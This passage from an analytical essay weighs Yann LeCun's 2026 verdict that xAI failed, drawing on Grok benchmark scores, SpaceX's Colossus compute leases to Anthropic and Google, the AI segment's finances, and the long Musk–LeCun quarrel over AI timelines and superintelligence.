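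The improvement in coding matters most for LeCun's argument, because Grok's weakness there had led Musk to push out Guodong Zhang in March. Artificial Analysis also tests models inside coding-agent programs, where Grok 4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It cost $2.49 a task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. On factual questions, Grok 4.5 gave more correct answers than Grok 4.3, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, rose from 25% to 54%.

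Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast dismissed that as marketing and said no independent evaluation existed. It cited SpaceX's own results on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, where Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of the problems and Fable 5 solved 80.4%. But Musk's description was close enough to the truth, because Fable is a stronger class of model than Opus, and Artificial Analysis had scored Grok 4.5 only two points below Opus 4.8.

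Grok 4.5 held fourth place only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. By 17 July, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Fable 5, and Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, within three. Grok 4.5 had not changed, but it was now five points behind OpenAI instead of one.

Grok 4.6 again closed most of the gap with the leading models in August. Artificial Analysis gave it 61, in line with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62). Grok did best on long agent tasks. On one private test of office work, it scored lower than Opus 5 but needed about half as many steps and a quarter of the input tokens. SpaceX kept the price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

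The table compares the best public Grok with its rivals on the same index. Scores are comparable within a row but not always between rows, because Artificial Analysis changed the index over time. It improved its grading on 6 August, which raised scores slightly, then introduced harder tasks on 4 September and another set later that month.

| Date | Grok | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
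| July 2025 | Grok 4, in first place | Lower | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| 16 June 2026 | Grok 4.3: 38 | Fable 5: 60 (unavailable); Opus 4.8: 56 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Below 56 |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Below 54 |
| 17 July 2026 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 | — |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6: 61 | Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 61 | Below 61 |
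| September 2026 | Grok 4.6, outside the top six | Fable 5.1: 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Outside the top six |

The September row shows how quickly a model can lose a good position. The six leading models that Artificial Analysis listed came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Grok 4.6 still came second on a test of business tasks such as finance and customer support, with 66.7% to GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. In August, no model was both better than Grok 4.6 and cheaper to run per task, but in September that was true only of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers.

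SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and it was still the newest full release in early December. Musk had forecast in August that it would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). In SpaceX's own results, reported by Deutscher (2026) in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, it clearly beat Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but lost to GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX also boasted of a low cost per task on CursorBench, a test its own subsidiary had developed, and compared Grok with versions of rival models that put quality ahead of cost. Grok 4.7 may well have been better than every model available when Musk made the forecast, but a stronger one was available by the time it came out.

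### How many months behind

AI scores were rising so fast in 2026 that an 18-point gap meant only a modest delay. When LeCun spoke, the best model available to the public was Opus 4.8. Grok 4.6 clearly passed that level on 12 August. xAI was therefore at least two months behind in June, and somewhat more counting from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.8.

In August, xAI trailed OpenAI by about five weeks, the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. It was further behind Anthropic, because Grok 4.6 still scored one point below Fable 5, which had come out in June. A one-point difference on an index like this matters little to users, so "about two months" is a fair estimate.

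The gap seems to have widened since. On 10 November, someone asked Musk on X whether Grok 4.8, then in testing, could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He said it couldn't, and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 would probably surpass it, perhaps in two or three months, 新智元 reported. Even if he is right, xAI will have reached that level at least two months after Anthropic, which will probably have improved its own models by then.

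LeCun never said whether a lab two or three months behind the leaders still counts as competing at the frontier. A customer who needs the best model has little reason to choose Grok, but many customers would use a model as good as the best one from the spring if it were much cheaper. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both beat Google over the summer, so if Google was competing at the frontier then, xAI was too.

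### Few signs of customers

LeCun's verdict is better supported if failure means a lack of customers. In June 2025, when investors were eager to put money into xAI, Thompson asked whether anyone was actually using its products. A year later, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Top analyst* that Grok trailed its competitors in adoption. The headline cited an estimate that AI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's $2 trillion value and called Grok's numbers "almost comical" by comparison.

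xAI also lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to McIntyre (2026) in *Grok Was Always Going To Cripple SpaceX*. Some of that revenue presumably came from advertising and subscriptions on X, so Grok itself earned less. McIntyre also wrote that Grok had already lost its chance to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even if his figures are accurate, that forecast may be premature, because he made it on 23 June, 15 days before Grok 4.5 came out.

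Musk's own staff did not always use Grok. FX Leaders reported in the spring that some SpaceX engineers were reluctant to use it for coding, and Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that xAI employees often used Claude instead. Employees have good reason to prefer their company's product, and they know its faults better than outsiders do. These reports predate Grok 4.5 and may be out of date.

The new models at least gave businesses a reason to consider them. In July, Peers sounded surprised in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX's AI unit had started to offer products of value to businesses. Buying Cursor also gave SpaceX many paying programmers at once. But Cursor attracted them before SpaceX owned it, so their subscriptions are evidence of demand for Cursor. For LeCun to be wrong about the business, Grok's own sales would have to rise, and good test results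 alone don't show that they have.

### What Musk admitted

Musk agreed with much of this. On 9 July, the day after Grok 4.5 launched, the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported his reply to an X user who had said Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Musk, who had written in September 2025 that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", replied that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI". He said no other company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

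Musk's praise for Anthropic was a striking reversal, but a less damaging one than his admission in March that xAI needed rebuilding. Anthropic was by then a large paying customer of his data centres, which gave him a commercial reason to praise it. In the same post, he promised never to cut it off in a way that would hurt it badly. The praise was also accurate, since Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index that week.

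The Examiner added that Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.5 as the top model from any company other than Anthropic, but GPT-5.5 was a point ahead of it on the main index. The newspaper may have used the ranking from one of the index's component tests, which measures how well agents do office work. Grok came fourth on that test, just below Opus 4.8.

Musk was blunter when he first addressed his new staff at Cursor, around 15 August. He told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but xAI had "fallen behind", that Grok desperately needed to catch up, and that he wasn't used to losing. He also praised Anthropic. Five people described the meeting to The Information, whose report Gizmodo summarised.

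The Information used "Grok Is Falling Behind" in its headline, which is misleading about the models. Grok 4.6 had caught up with OpenAI's best public model about three days earlier, so Grok was behind but gaining. Musk seems to have been talking about the market, where Grok was far from the lead. He was also trying to motivate people he had just paid $60 billion for, which gave him a reason not to say that things were going well without them. Still, his remarks don't support the view that xAI was in good shape in the summer of 2026.

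### Whether money can replace a founding team

The best argument against LeCun is that an owner as rich as Musk doesn't need to keep a founding team, because he can buy chips and data centres and hire new researchers if the old ones leave. Thompson credited the success of Grok 3 largely to the power of Nvidia's chips, and thought it would push competitors to spend even more. Grok's progress in the summer of 2026 seems to support this argument. It rose from 38 points to 61 in under two months, after every founder except Musk had left.

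Meta's recovery also supports the argument, since LeCun's former employer is another rich company that fell behind and caught up. Axios reported in August that Musk and Zuckerberg had both forced their way back into the top ranks after a long time in the second tier. In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than Grok 4.6.

xAI had Colossus throughout the months when it fell from first place to below the free Chinese models, so something other than a lack of chips must explain the fall, though money may explain how it got back into contention. LeCun would presumably blame the loss of people. The dates only partly fit that explanation, because Grok's coding model was already behind in 2025, when eight of the 11 founders were still there. Musk's complaints about the models' quality then contributed to at least one of the later exits. Poor results were probably as much a cause of the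 founders' exits as a consequence of them.

The departed founders may also deserve some credit for the recovery. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) explains that Grok 4.5 grew out of a base model called V9, which Musk first disclosed in late May. The last founders had left only two months earlier, and some of them may well have worked on V9's plans or data. Cursor contributed later, when xAI trained the finished base model further on Cursor's data. Grok 4.7 is a better test of the new team because it has a newer base model, but it can't settle the question without independent results to compare with those for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

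None of this refutes LeCun's belief that a lab needs top researchers. Musk spent $60 billion on an experienced team, which suggests he agrees. LeCun was wrong to assume that Musk's reputation would stop him from getting one. But LeCun may still be right in the longer term, if the people from Cursor find Musk as hard to work for as some of the founders did.

In June, Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. SpaceX released one new version of Grok each month from July to September, but made no full release in October or November. The rewritten software might speed up development. Musk said in August that he planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years, hoping to create the world's best AI engineer.

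Musk's forecasts for Grok 5 deserve little weight, though. In August 2025 he said it would be out by the end of that year and would be "crushingly good" (Kanchwala, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*). He later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. His latest estimate is two or three months from 10 November, which means January or February 2027, more than a year after the original deadline.

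## What renting out Colossus shows

LeCun told CNBC that Musk rents out xAI's data centres because it is "the only way he can recoup the costs". He was right that xAI's own products couldn't cover those costs. In early 2026, Grok, X and the rest of SpaceX's AI segment together took in about $270 million a month. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use some of the chips. But renting has been a much better business than his remark suggests. By the autumn, it had probably made the AI segment profitable at the operating level, although SpaceX was still spending far more on new data centres than its tenants paid.

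### Chips, power and cost

Colossus 1 is in a former factory in Memphis. Colossus 2 is a group of data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. Both use graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once and do most of the computing for training and running AI models. Nvidia makes the ones that SpaceX rents out.

Builders usually measure a data centre by the power it can draw, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. In its filing of 1 June, SpaceX put the two sites' combined power at about 1.0 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. For the second quarter, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier. SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, a month faster than Colossus 1. It says an ordinary 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site takes about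 two years.

Colossus 1 seems much smaller than the other site. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* reports that Anthropic's lease covers about 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's filing lists 325,000 GPUs across both sites, so the lower figure probably refers to Colossus 1 alone.

The cost is harder to establish. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the first two clusters of Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which are the most expensive part. At that rate, a full gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion, but the AI segment's capital spending (money for long-lasting things such as buildings and chips) came to $20.5 billion in the 15 months to March 2026. The article must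 therefore be wrong to suggest that SpaceX could earn back its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month.

Anthropic's rent comes to $15 billion a year, so SpaceX would take about 16 months to collect $20.5 billion, before subtracting the costs of electricity, staff and repairs. This estimate is rough because it leaves out what xAI spent in 2024, which makes the payback look too quick, and includes equipment that Anthropic doesn't use, which makes it look too slow. Still, a payback of a year or two would be very good for a data centre, if the tenant stays that long.

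### How the leases work

In a compute lease, SpaceX buys the chips, installs them with storage and networking, and keeps everything running. The tenant pays a monthly fee, runs its own software on the chips remotely, and keeps ownership of its models and data. It gets the capacity quickly without spending billions up front. SpaceX takes the risk that the chips will lose their value when Nvidia releases better ones.

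SpaceX disclosed the Anthropic lease in its prospectus and the Google lease in a separate filing on 5 June, a week before its shares began trading. Both tenants got a discount while SpaceX brought their chips online. Google's discount lasted through September, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). The totals and the fees per GPU in the table are calculated from the other figures.

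| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee runs | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Total at the full fee | $43.8 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Fee per GPU per month | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |
| Who can end it | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after the first three months | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |

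Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, most likely because it gets newer chips, which do far more work than older ones. Anthropic's share includes Colossus 1, which dates from 2024. Google may also have been willing to pay extra for capacity at short notice.

Neither tenant has promised to stay until 2029. The figure in headlines such as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) includes every monthly fee to the end of the term. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, objected that the contract requires much less than $30 billion, and that SpaceX has to spend the cash needed to earn the money before it arrives. The objection is correct. Google could give notice on 1 January 2027 and leave by about the end of March, having paid the full fee for six months, or $5.5 billion. Verdict reports that Google could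 also cancel after a month's grace, or take fewer chips for less money, if SpaceX failed to supply all the chips by 30 September.

Anthropic's commitment is shorter still. The first public version of the prospectus, dated 20 May and quoted by Willison (2026), mentioned 90 days' notice but no minimum term. The 1 June version added an initial three-month period. That period has passed, so Anthropic is now committed to at most about $3.75 billion of future rent.

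The short notice also suits SpaceX, which can take the chips back if it needs them for Grok. Musk has promised not to cut Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly, but the contract would let him do so with 90 days' notice.

### The AI segment's accounts

When LeCun spoke, SpaceX's latest results covered January to March 2026, the quarter of the $2.5 billion operating loss. The company has since reported results for two more quarters.

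| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.20 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82 billion | Loss of $2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Probably a profit | $16.4 billion |

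Three months of Google's rent, at $920 million a month, come to $2.76 billion, about $290 million more than the AI business lost in the first quarter. That doesn't mean the rent alone would make the business profitable, because SpaceX has to cover power, staff and chip depreciation out of that revenue. The loss also comes from a quarter in which neither tenant had paid anything, and Google's full fee only began in October, by which time the business had changed a great deal.

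The ageing of the chips matters most here because it affects when their price reduces profit. When SpaceX buys a GPU, the whole price counts as capital spending at once. The company then subtracts part of that price from profit each quarter over the years it expects to use the chip, a process called depreciation. A data-centre business can therefore report a profit while spending much more cash than it takes in.

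The rents first appeared in the results for April to June, when AI revenue tripled and the loss halved. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one buyer, named only as "Customer B", which the article takes to be Anthropic. That share of the company's $7.8 billion revenue is about $1.5 billion, even though Anthropic was paying a reduced fee and only from May. The rest of the AI segment brought in roughly $1.0 billion, up from $0.8 billion the quarter before, so nearly all the segment's growth came from rent.

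*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue from the AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", then almost tripled again, to $7.56 billion in July to September. Anthropic's rent at the full rate would be $3.75 billion, about half of the total. The rest includes Google's reduced fee, about six weeks of sales by Cursor, and whatever Grok and X earned.

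Gerut doesn't give the AI segment's operating result, but the figures for the rest of the company narrow it down. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from the connectivity segment, mostly Starlink. If the three segments' results added up to the company's total, as they did in the two earlier quarters, the AI and rocket segments together made about $420 million. The rocket segment had lost $542 million in the spring. Unless it earned more than $420 million this time, the AI segment made a profit, and if the rocket segment lost as much as before, that profit was close to $1 billion.

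Google's rent no longer has an operating loss to cover, so it is more useful to compare it with capital spending, which EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) puts at $16.44 billion for the latest quarter. Google's full rent would pay for 17% of that, and Google's and Anthropic's together, at $6.51 billion a quarter, would pay for 40%. In August, Peers' *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* compared the company to a young start-up because it had burned $16 billion of cash in a quarter, twice its revenue.

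So Musk has not recouped the costs yet. The AI segment's capital spending from the start of 2025 to September 2026 totals $52.7 billion. At $26 billion a year, the two leases would take about two years to bring in that much, before running costs. Some of the money went on capacity that neither company rents, and SpaceX may earn it back in other ways. But for now, SpaceX is spending much faster than the leases bring in money.

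### Spare chips or a shortage

LeCun says xAI is renting out its chips because it has no better use for them, and the revenue figures are the best evidence for this. Before the leases, the entire AI segment earned about a fifth of what Anthropic now pays each month. Few people outside the company would have expected Grok to earn an extra $1.25 billion a month if Musk had kept those GPUs for it. SpaceX counted 117 million people who used its AI features in March, but most of them evidently paid little or nothing.

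SpaceX told investors that for difficult work, compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence", and that AI leadership will depend on who can expand compute fastest. That makes the lease look odder, because a company that believed this and had a strong use for its chips would be reluctant to rent 325,000 of them to one of the two labs it most needed to catch.

How much xAI gave up depends on what share of its capacity it rented out. If Colossus 1 runs 220,000 GPUs on 300 megawatts, each GPU uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the two leases would use around 600 megawatts, a little over 40% of the capacity SpaceX had by the summer. The real share is probably higher, since newer chips tend to draw more power, but Musk still kept a very large part of his capacity.

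Some of what Musk rented out may have been awkward for xAI to use. A Wccftech headline in June described xAI abandoning the "messy GPU mix" of Colossus 1. Training a large model splits one job across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Mixing chip types causes much less trouble in answering users' questions, because each question needs only a few chips. If this was Musk's reason for renting it out, xAI had no good use for an older data centre once it had a newer one, which is a much smaller failing than having no use for chips at all.

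The other explanation is that chips are scarce and SpaceX had some to rent out. Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest networks of data centres in the world, yet it agreed to pay a competitor $920 million a month. The Next Web reported that Google described the deal as bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. At that price, many owners would rent out chips they could have used themselves.

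Renting to competitors isn't generally a sign of failure, either. Google sells computing to Anthropic through its cloud business, and hardly anyone concludes that Google's own models have failed. The comparison is limited, though, because Google built its cloud business to rent out computers, while xAI built Colossus to train Grok. In a July article about the leases, Fortune (2026) described the compute SpaceX was renting out as "unused". That is closer to LeCun's account, but the article also treats the leases as a strength because they bring in immediate revenue from existing infrastructure.

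SpaceX's spending is more consistent with the shortage than with a simple surplus. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the AI segment's capital spending doubled to $15.8 billion in the quarter when SpaceX signed the Anthropic lease. It rose again in the next quarter. A company that had more chips than it could use and didn't expect to find more tenants would have stopped buying them. SpaceX must expect either that Grok will need the new capacity or that someone else will rent it.

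The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic and Google could earn more from these chips than xAI could, partly because chips were scarce and partly because Grok had so few paying customers. LeCun is right about Grok's lack of paying customers. His "only" is an overstatement, because Musk kept perhaps half of the capacity for other uses, and Starlink's profits were also helping to pay for the construction.

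### Hoffman's criticism and SpaceX's answer

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made a related criticism in June when he called the business a "premium-priced CoreWeave". CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips and rents them to AI developers. Hoffman was suggesting that investors were paying the price of a leading AI lab for something closer to a chip rental business.

LeCun had a point on the figures available in June. AI accounted for an estimated 71% of SpaceX's value, or about $1.4 trillion. The AI segment's revenue was then running at $3.3 billion a year, so investors were paying more than 400 times annual sales. By the third quarter, revenue was running at $30 billion a year, so the same valuation would be about 47 times sales. That is still a very high price, particularly when half the revenue comes from one tenant that can leave in three months.

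Hoffman has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he stands to gain if investors think less of xAI. His interest is a little mixed, though, because Anthropic relies on Colossus and would suffer if SpaceX ran out of money to run it. Whatever his motives, his account of where the growth came from has held up well.

SpaceX's answer is its "dual monetization strategy", under which it can use chips for Grok or rent them out, and switch between the two as demand changes. It told investors that it had enough compute for its own models and Anthropic's needs, was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and expected to sign more such leases. On this view, the rent pays for more data centres than Grok could support alone, and xAI benefits from the extra scale.

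Events have partly supported this. Grok nearly caught up with the leading models over the summer while Anthropic was using hundreds of thousands of Musk's GPUs, so the lease can't have left xAI short of compute. Grok 5 is still not out, but its original deadline had passed before SpaceX signed either lease. The claim that SpaceX can easily take capacity back is weaker, because SpaceX now depends on the rent. Ending Anthropic's lease today would remove about half of the AI segment's revenue.

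The strategy also needs many more tenants. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that construction on this scale requires customers beyond the technology industry, and SpaceX hasn't disclosed how much it earns from such customers. Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028, according to figures Gerut cites, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Anthropic's and Google's leases will both end by mid-2029, even if the companies stay for the full term.

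## Musk's response and the quarrel between the two men

As far as anyone has reported, Musk has never answered LeCun's June interview. Gizmodo covered it the same day and, with no reply to report, cited the two men's 2024 argument. The retort from Musk under its headline is the site's own joke. Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’* (2026), published on 22 June, described the interview as renewing a long-running public disagreement. Over the summer Musk conceded that Anthropic led the field and that xAI had fallen behind, but he was talking to an X user and to his new staff at Cursor, not to LeCun.

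Some reports quoted Musk's remark that LeCun has been "out of touch with AI for a long time". Musk made it before the interview, according to eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst* (2026), which credits CNBC for it, so it can't be a reply. Neither eWeek nor The Next Web, which also quotes the remark, says when or where he made it.

### The argument over a job advert in May 2024

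The best-known clash began over Memorial Day weekend in May 2024, when Musk recruited for xAI on X. He wanted applicants who "believe in our mission of understanding the universe", which he said required a rigorous pursuit of the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024), LeCun, who was still at Meta, replied publicly that Musk "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform". He added that people who joined xAI would be working on something their boss says "will kill everyone".

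When someone suggested that it was odd for LeCun to stay at Meta and tell others they were wrong, he answered that he was "a scientist, not a business or product person". Musk then wrote that LeCun was "just following orders". Tesla Oracle's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist barges Elon Musk’s xAI job posting on X* takes this as a hint that Zuckerberg had told LeCun to post. That theory looks weaker now, because LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is still as critical of Musk.

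LeCun said Musk didn't seem to understand how research works. Musk asked what research LeCun had done in the last five years, and LeCun said he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022. "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" Musk replied. Eighty papers in 29 months is nearly three a month. LeCun presumably wrote most of them with colleagues, as heads of large research groups do, but he had answered Musk's question.

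At the end of the argument, LeCun brought up the importance of convolutional neural networks, the method that made him famous, and Musk said that Tesla doesn't use them much these days. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence against the value of LeCun's contribution, since engineers often replace methods that earlier products depended on.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus scored the quarrel as a draw, one point each. He agreed with LeCun that Musk was damaging his own legacy with his politics, conspiracy theories and hype. But he took a point off LeCun for suggesting that Musk would die bitter and forgotten, which Marcus thought petty, and implausible given Musk's electric cars, satellites and reusable rockets. He also noted that LeCun had started the fight, which is true of this quarrel, since Musk's advert hadn't mentioned LeCun.

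### How soon AI will surpass people

The two men disagree most substantially about how fast AI will advance. Musk has made a series of predictions with specific dates, and the ones whose dates have passed were wrong.

| When Musk said it | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | Teslas will drive themselves anywhere | 2021 | Wrong |
| April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 | Wrong |
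| April 2024 | AI will exceed all humans together | About 2029 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI will be smarter than all of humanity, and robots will outnumber people | 2030 | Not yet due, but the part about robots looks very unlikely |
| July 2026 | AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Not yet due |
| 31 August 2026 | AI will be superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

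Musk's 2024 forecast was already part of the quarrel in May of that year. Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* gives 2024 as the target date for the first half of the forecast, which is a year too early. Marcus (2026) quotes Musk at length in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In April 2024, Musk said "around the end of next year", that is, the end of 2025.

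Marcus thinks Musk has simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. He says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both predictions and got no answer. But the new prediction leaves out anything that requires "shaping atoms", so it doesn't cover cars or robots, where Musk's forecasts have done worst.

Musk has also postponed his predicted date for AI overtaking humanity as a whole. In April 2024 he guessed that it would take five years. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it would still take roughly five years, according to a summary of the interview by SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*. In the same interview he doubted that people would still be in control in ten years.

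LeCun has given hardly any dates in the quarrel, so his record is harder to judge. He usually names something that AI still can't do, and his favourite example is driving. In May 2024, according to Xataka On, he objected that there weren't even reliable self-driving cars yet, despite all the data available to train them. That was debatable, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in parts of a few American cities.

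By February 2026 LeCun was using a stricter test. In a speech in India, reported in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026), he granted that AI can pass the bar exam and excel at mathematics olympiads, but said that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. This test measures how quickly a machine learns, so a car that drove perfectly after millions of hours of training would still fail. That makes it a good test for a scientist, but it is less useful for predicting which products will work, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and sell it to many customers.

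Both men have been wrong. Musk's predicted dates were too early. LeCun insisted in 2024 that human-level AI was still far off, but two and a half years later AI had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

### Research, politics and lies

The argument about research was partly about what counts as an achievement. When Musk asked LeCun what he had done, LeCun answered with the number of papers he had published. Talk of restricting what his scientists could publish later helped push him to leave Meta. Musk seems to count what ends up in a product, which would explain why he thought Tesla's current software was a good answer to a point about convolutional networks.

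This may also be what Musk means by "out of touch". The 80 papers disprove any claim that LeCun has stopped doing research, but Musk has more of a case if he means that LeCun bet against large language models during the years when they improved fastest.

LeCun has been consistently rude about Musk's politics. In 2024 he wrote that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network, but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype". He tends to connect the politics to Musk's broken promises. In a post from his time at Meta, quoted in Futurism's *I don't hate Elon. I hate his lies*, he imagined Musk admitting to having lied about Tesla's Full Self-Driving for eight years and then asking people to believe him about politics and everything else.

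The evidence supports LeCun's charge of hype better than his charge of lies. Musk said for nearly a decade that self-driving cars would arrive the next year, as Futurism notes, and after the first few misses he had good reason to know better. But he has been overoptimistic about nearly everything he builds, including products he had no obvious reason to deceive people about, and he may well have believed each date when he gave it.

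### Superintelligence and self-driving cars in November 2026

The most recent exchange began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Musk replied to the science presenter Liv Boeree on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) takes this wording from a news site, and *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) gives the same words and links to the post. The singularity is a supposed point at which self-improving AI makes technology advance too fast for people to control or predict.

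LeCun replied sarcastically that he had learned that day that we have superintelligence but still no cars with Level 5 autonomy, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), which has the fullest account. Level 5 is the top of the 0-to-5 scale for self-driving cars, and a car at that level could drive anywhere a person could. LeCun again brought up the 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice. He added that today's robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without any training, and that it was better not to discuss the intelligence of cats.

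Musk once promised that Teslas would reach Level 5 in 2021, but Andhrajyothy reports that even the new Cybercab is at Level 4. Musk now says that Tesla's cars don't need Level 5. He has also admitted that production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, will be slow because of problems with its safety, design and durability. He evidently uses the phrase "Welcome to the singularity" loosely, since on the same day as his post about superintelligence he also wrote it about a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software.

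Whether LeCun was right depends on what superintelligence means. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* gives a common definition, a machine that surpasses the best humans in almost every field. By that standard, Musk was wrong to say that superintelligence had "unequivocally" arrived. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast twelve weeks earlier, when he expected AI to become superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

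But LeCun's answer doesn't address what had impressed Musk. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and an AI that helps prove it is superhuman in at least one important way, even if it can't park a car. Most people would still call a great mathematician who can't drive intelligent. The better reading of LeCun's point is that skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to the physical world as easily as Musk assumes, and Tesla's record supports that.

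LeCun was contradicting not only Musk but also Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta and had also taken the proof as a sign that superintelligence is on its way. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang warned against any "handover" of society to AI. LeCun called an AI that can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), according to *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026).

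The exchange doesn't support xAI's side of the argument, because Musk was celebrating a result by Claude, which is made by a competitor that LeCun had said xAI couldn't match.

### LeCun as a judge of xAI

LeCun has plainly disliked Musk, or at least much of what he says and does, for years, which is a reason to discount his harsher phrases. But his dislike doesn't seem to determine how he rates a company. He praised Musk's cars and rockets in the middle of the 2024 quarrel, and he praised SpaceX and Tesla again in June 2026. He can also be scornful of people whose products he rates highly. He named Anthropic as one of the two labs xAI couldn't compete with, and by October he was calling its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

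LeCun also criticised Musk as an employer early, in May 2024, when only one of xAI's 11 other founders had left and that departure wasn't yet public. The last of them left 22 months later. Gizmodo thought it hard to deny that events had proved LeCun right about Musk as a boss.

LeCun's 2024 complaints were a poor guide to why xAI's founders left. He objected to conspiracy theories, hype and talk of AI killing everyone, and no founder has said that he left over any of those. The reported reasons were mostly overwork, illness, other plans and Musk's anger about the coding models. In 2026 LeCun made a different charge, that Musk had treated his team badly. It also took little foresight in 2024, after what had happened at Twitter, to expect trouble at a Musk company.

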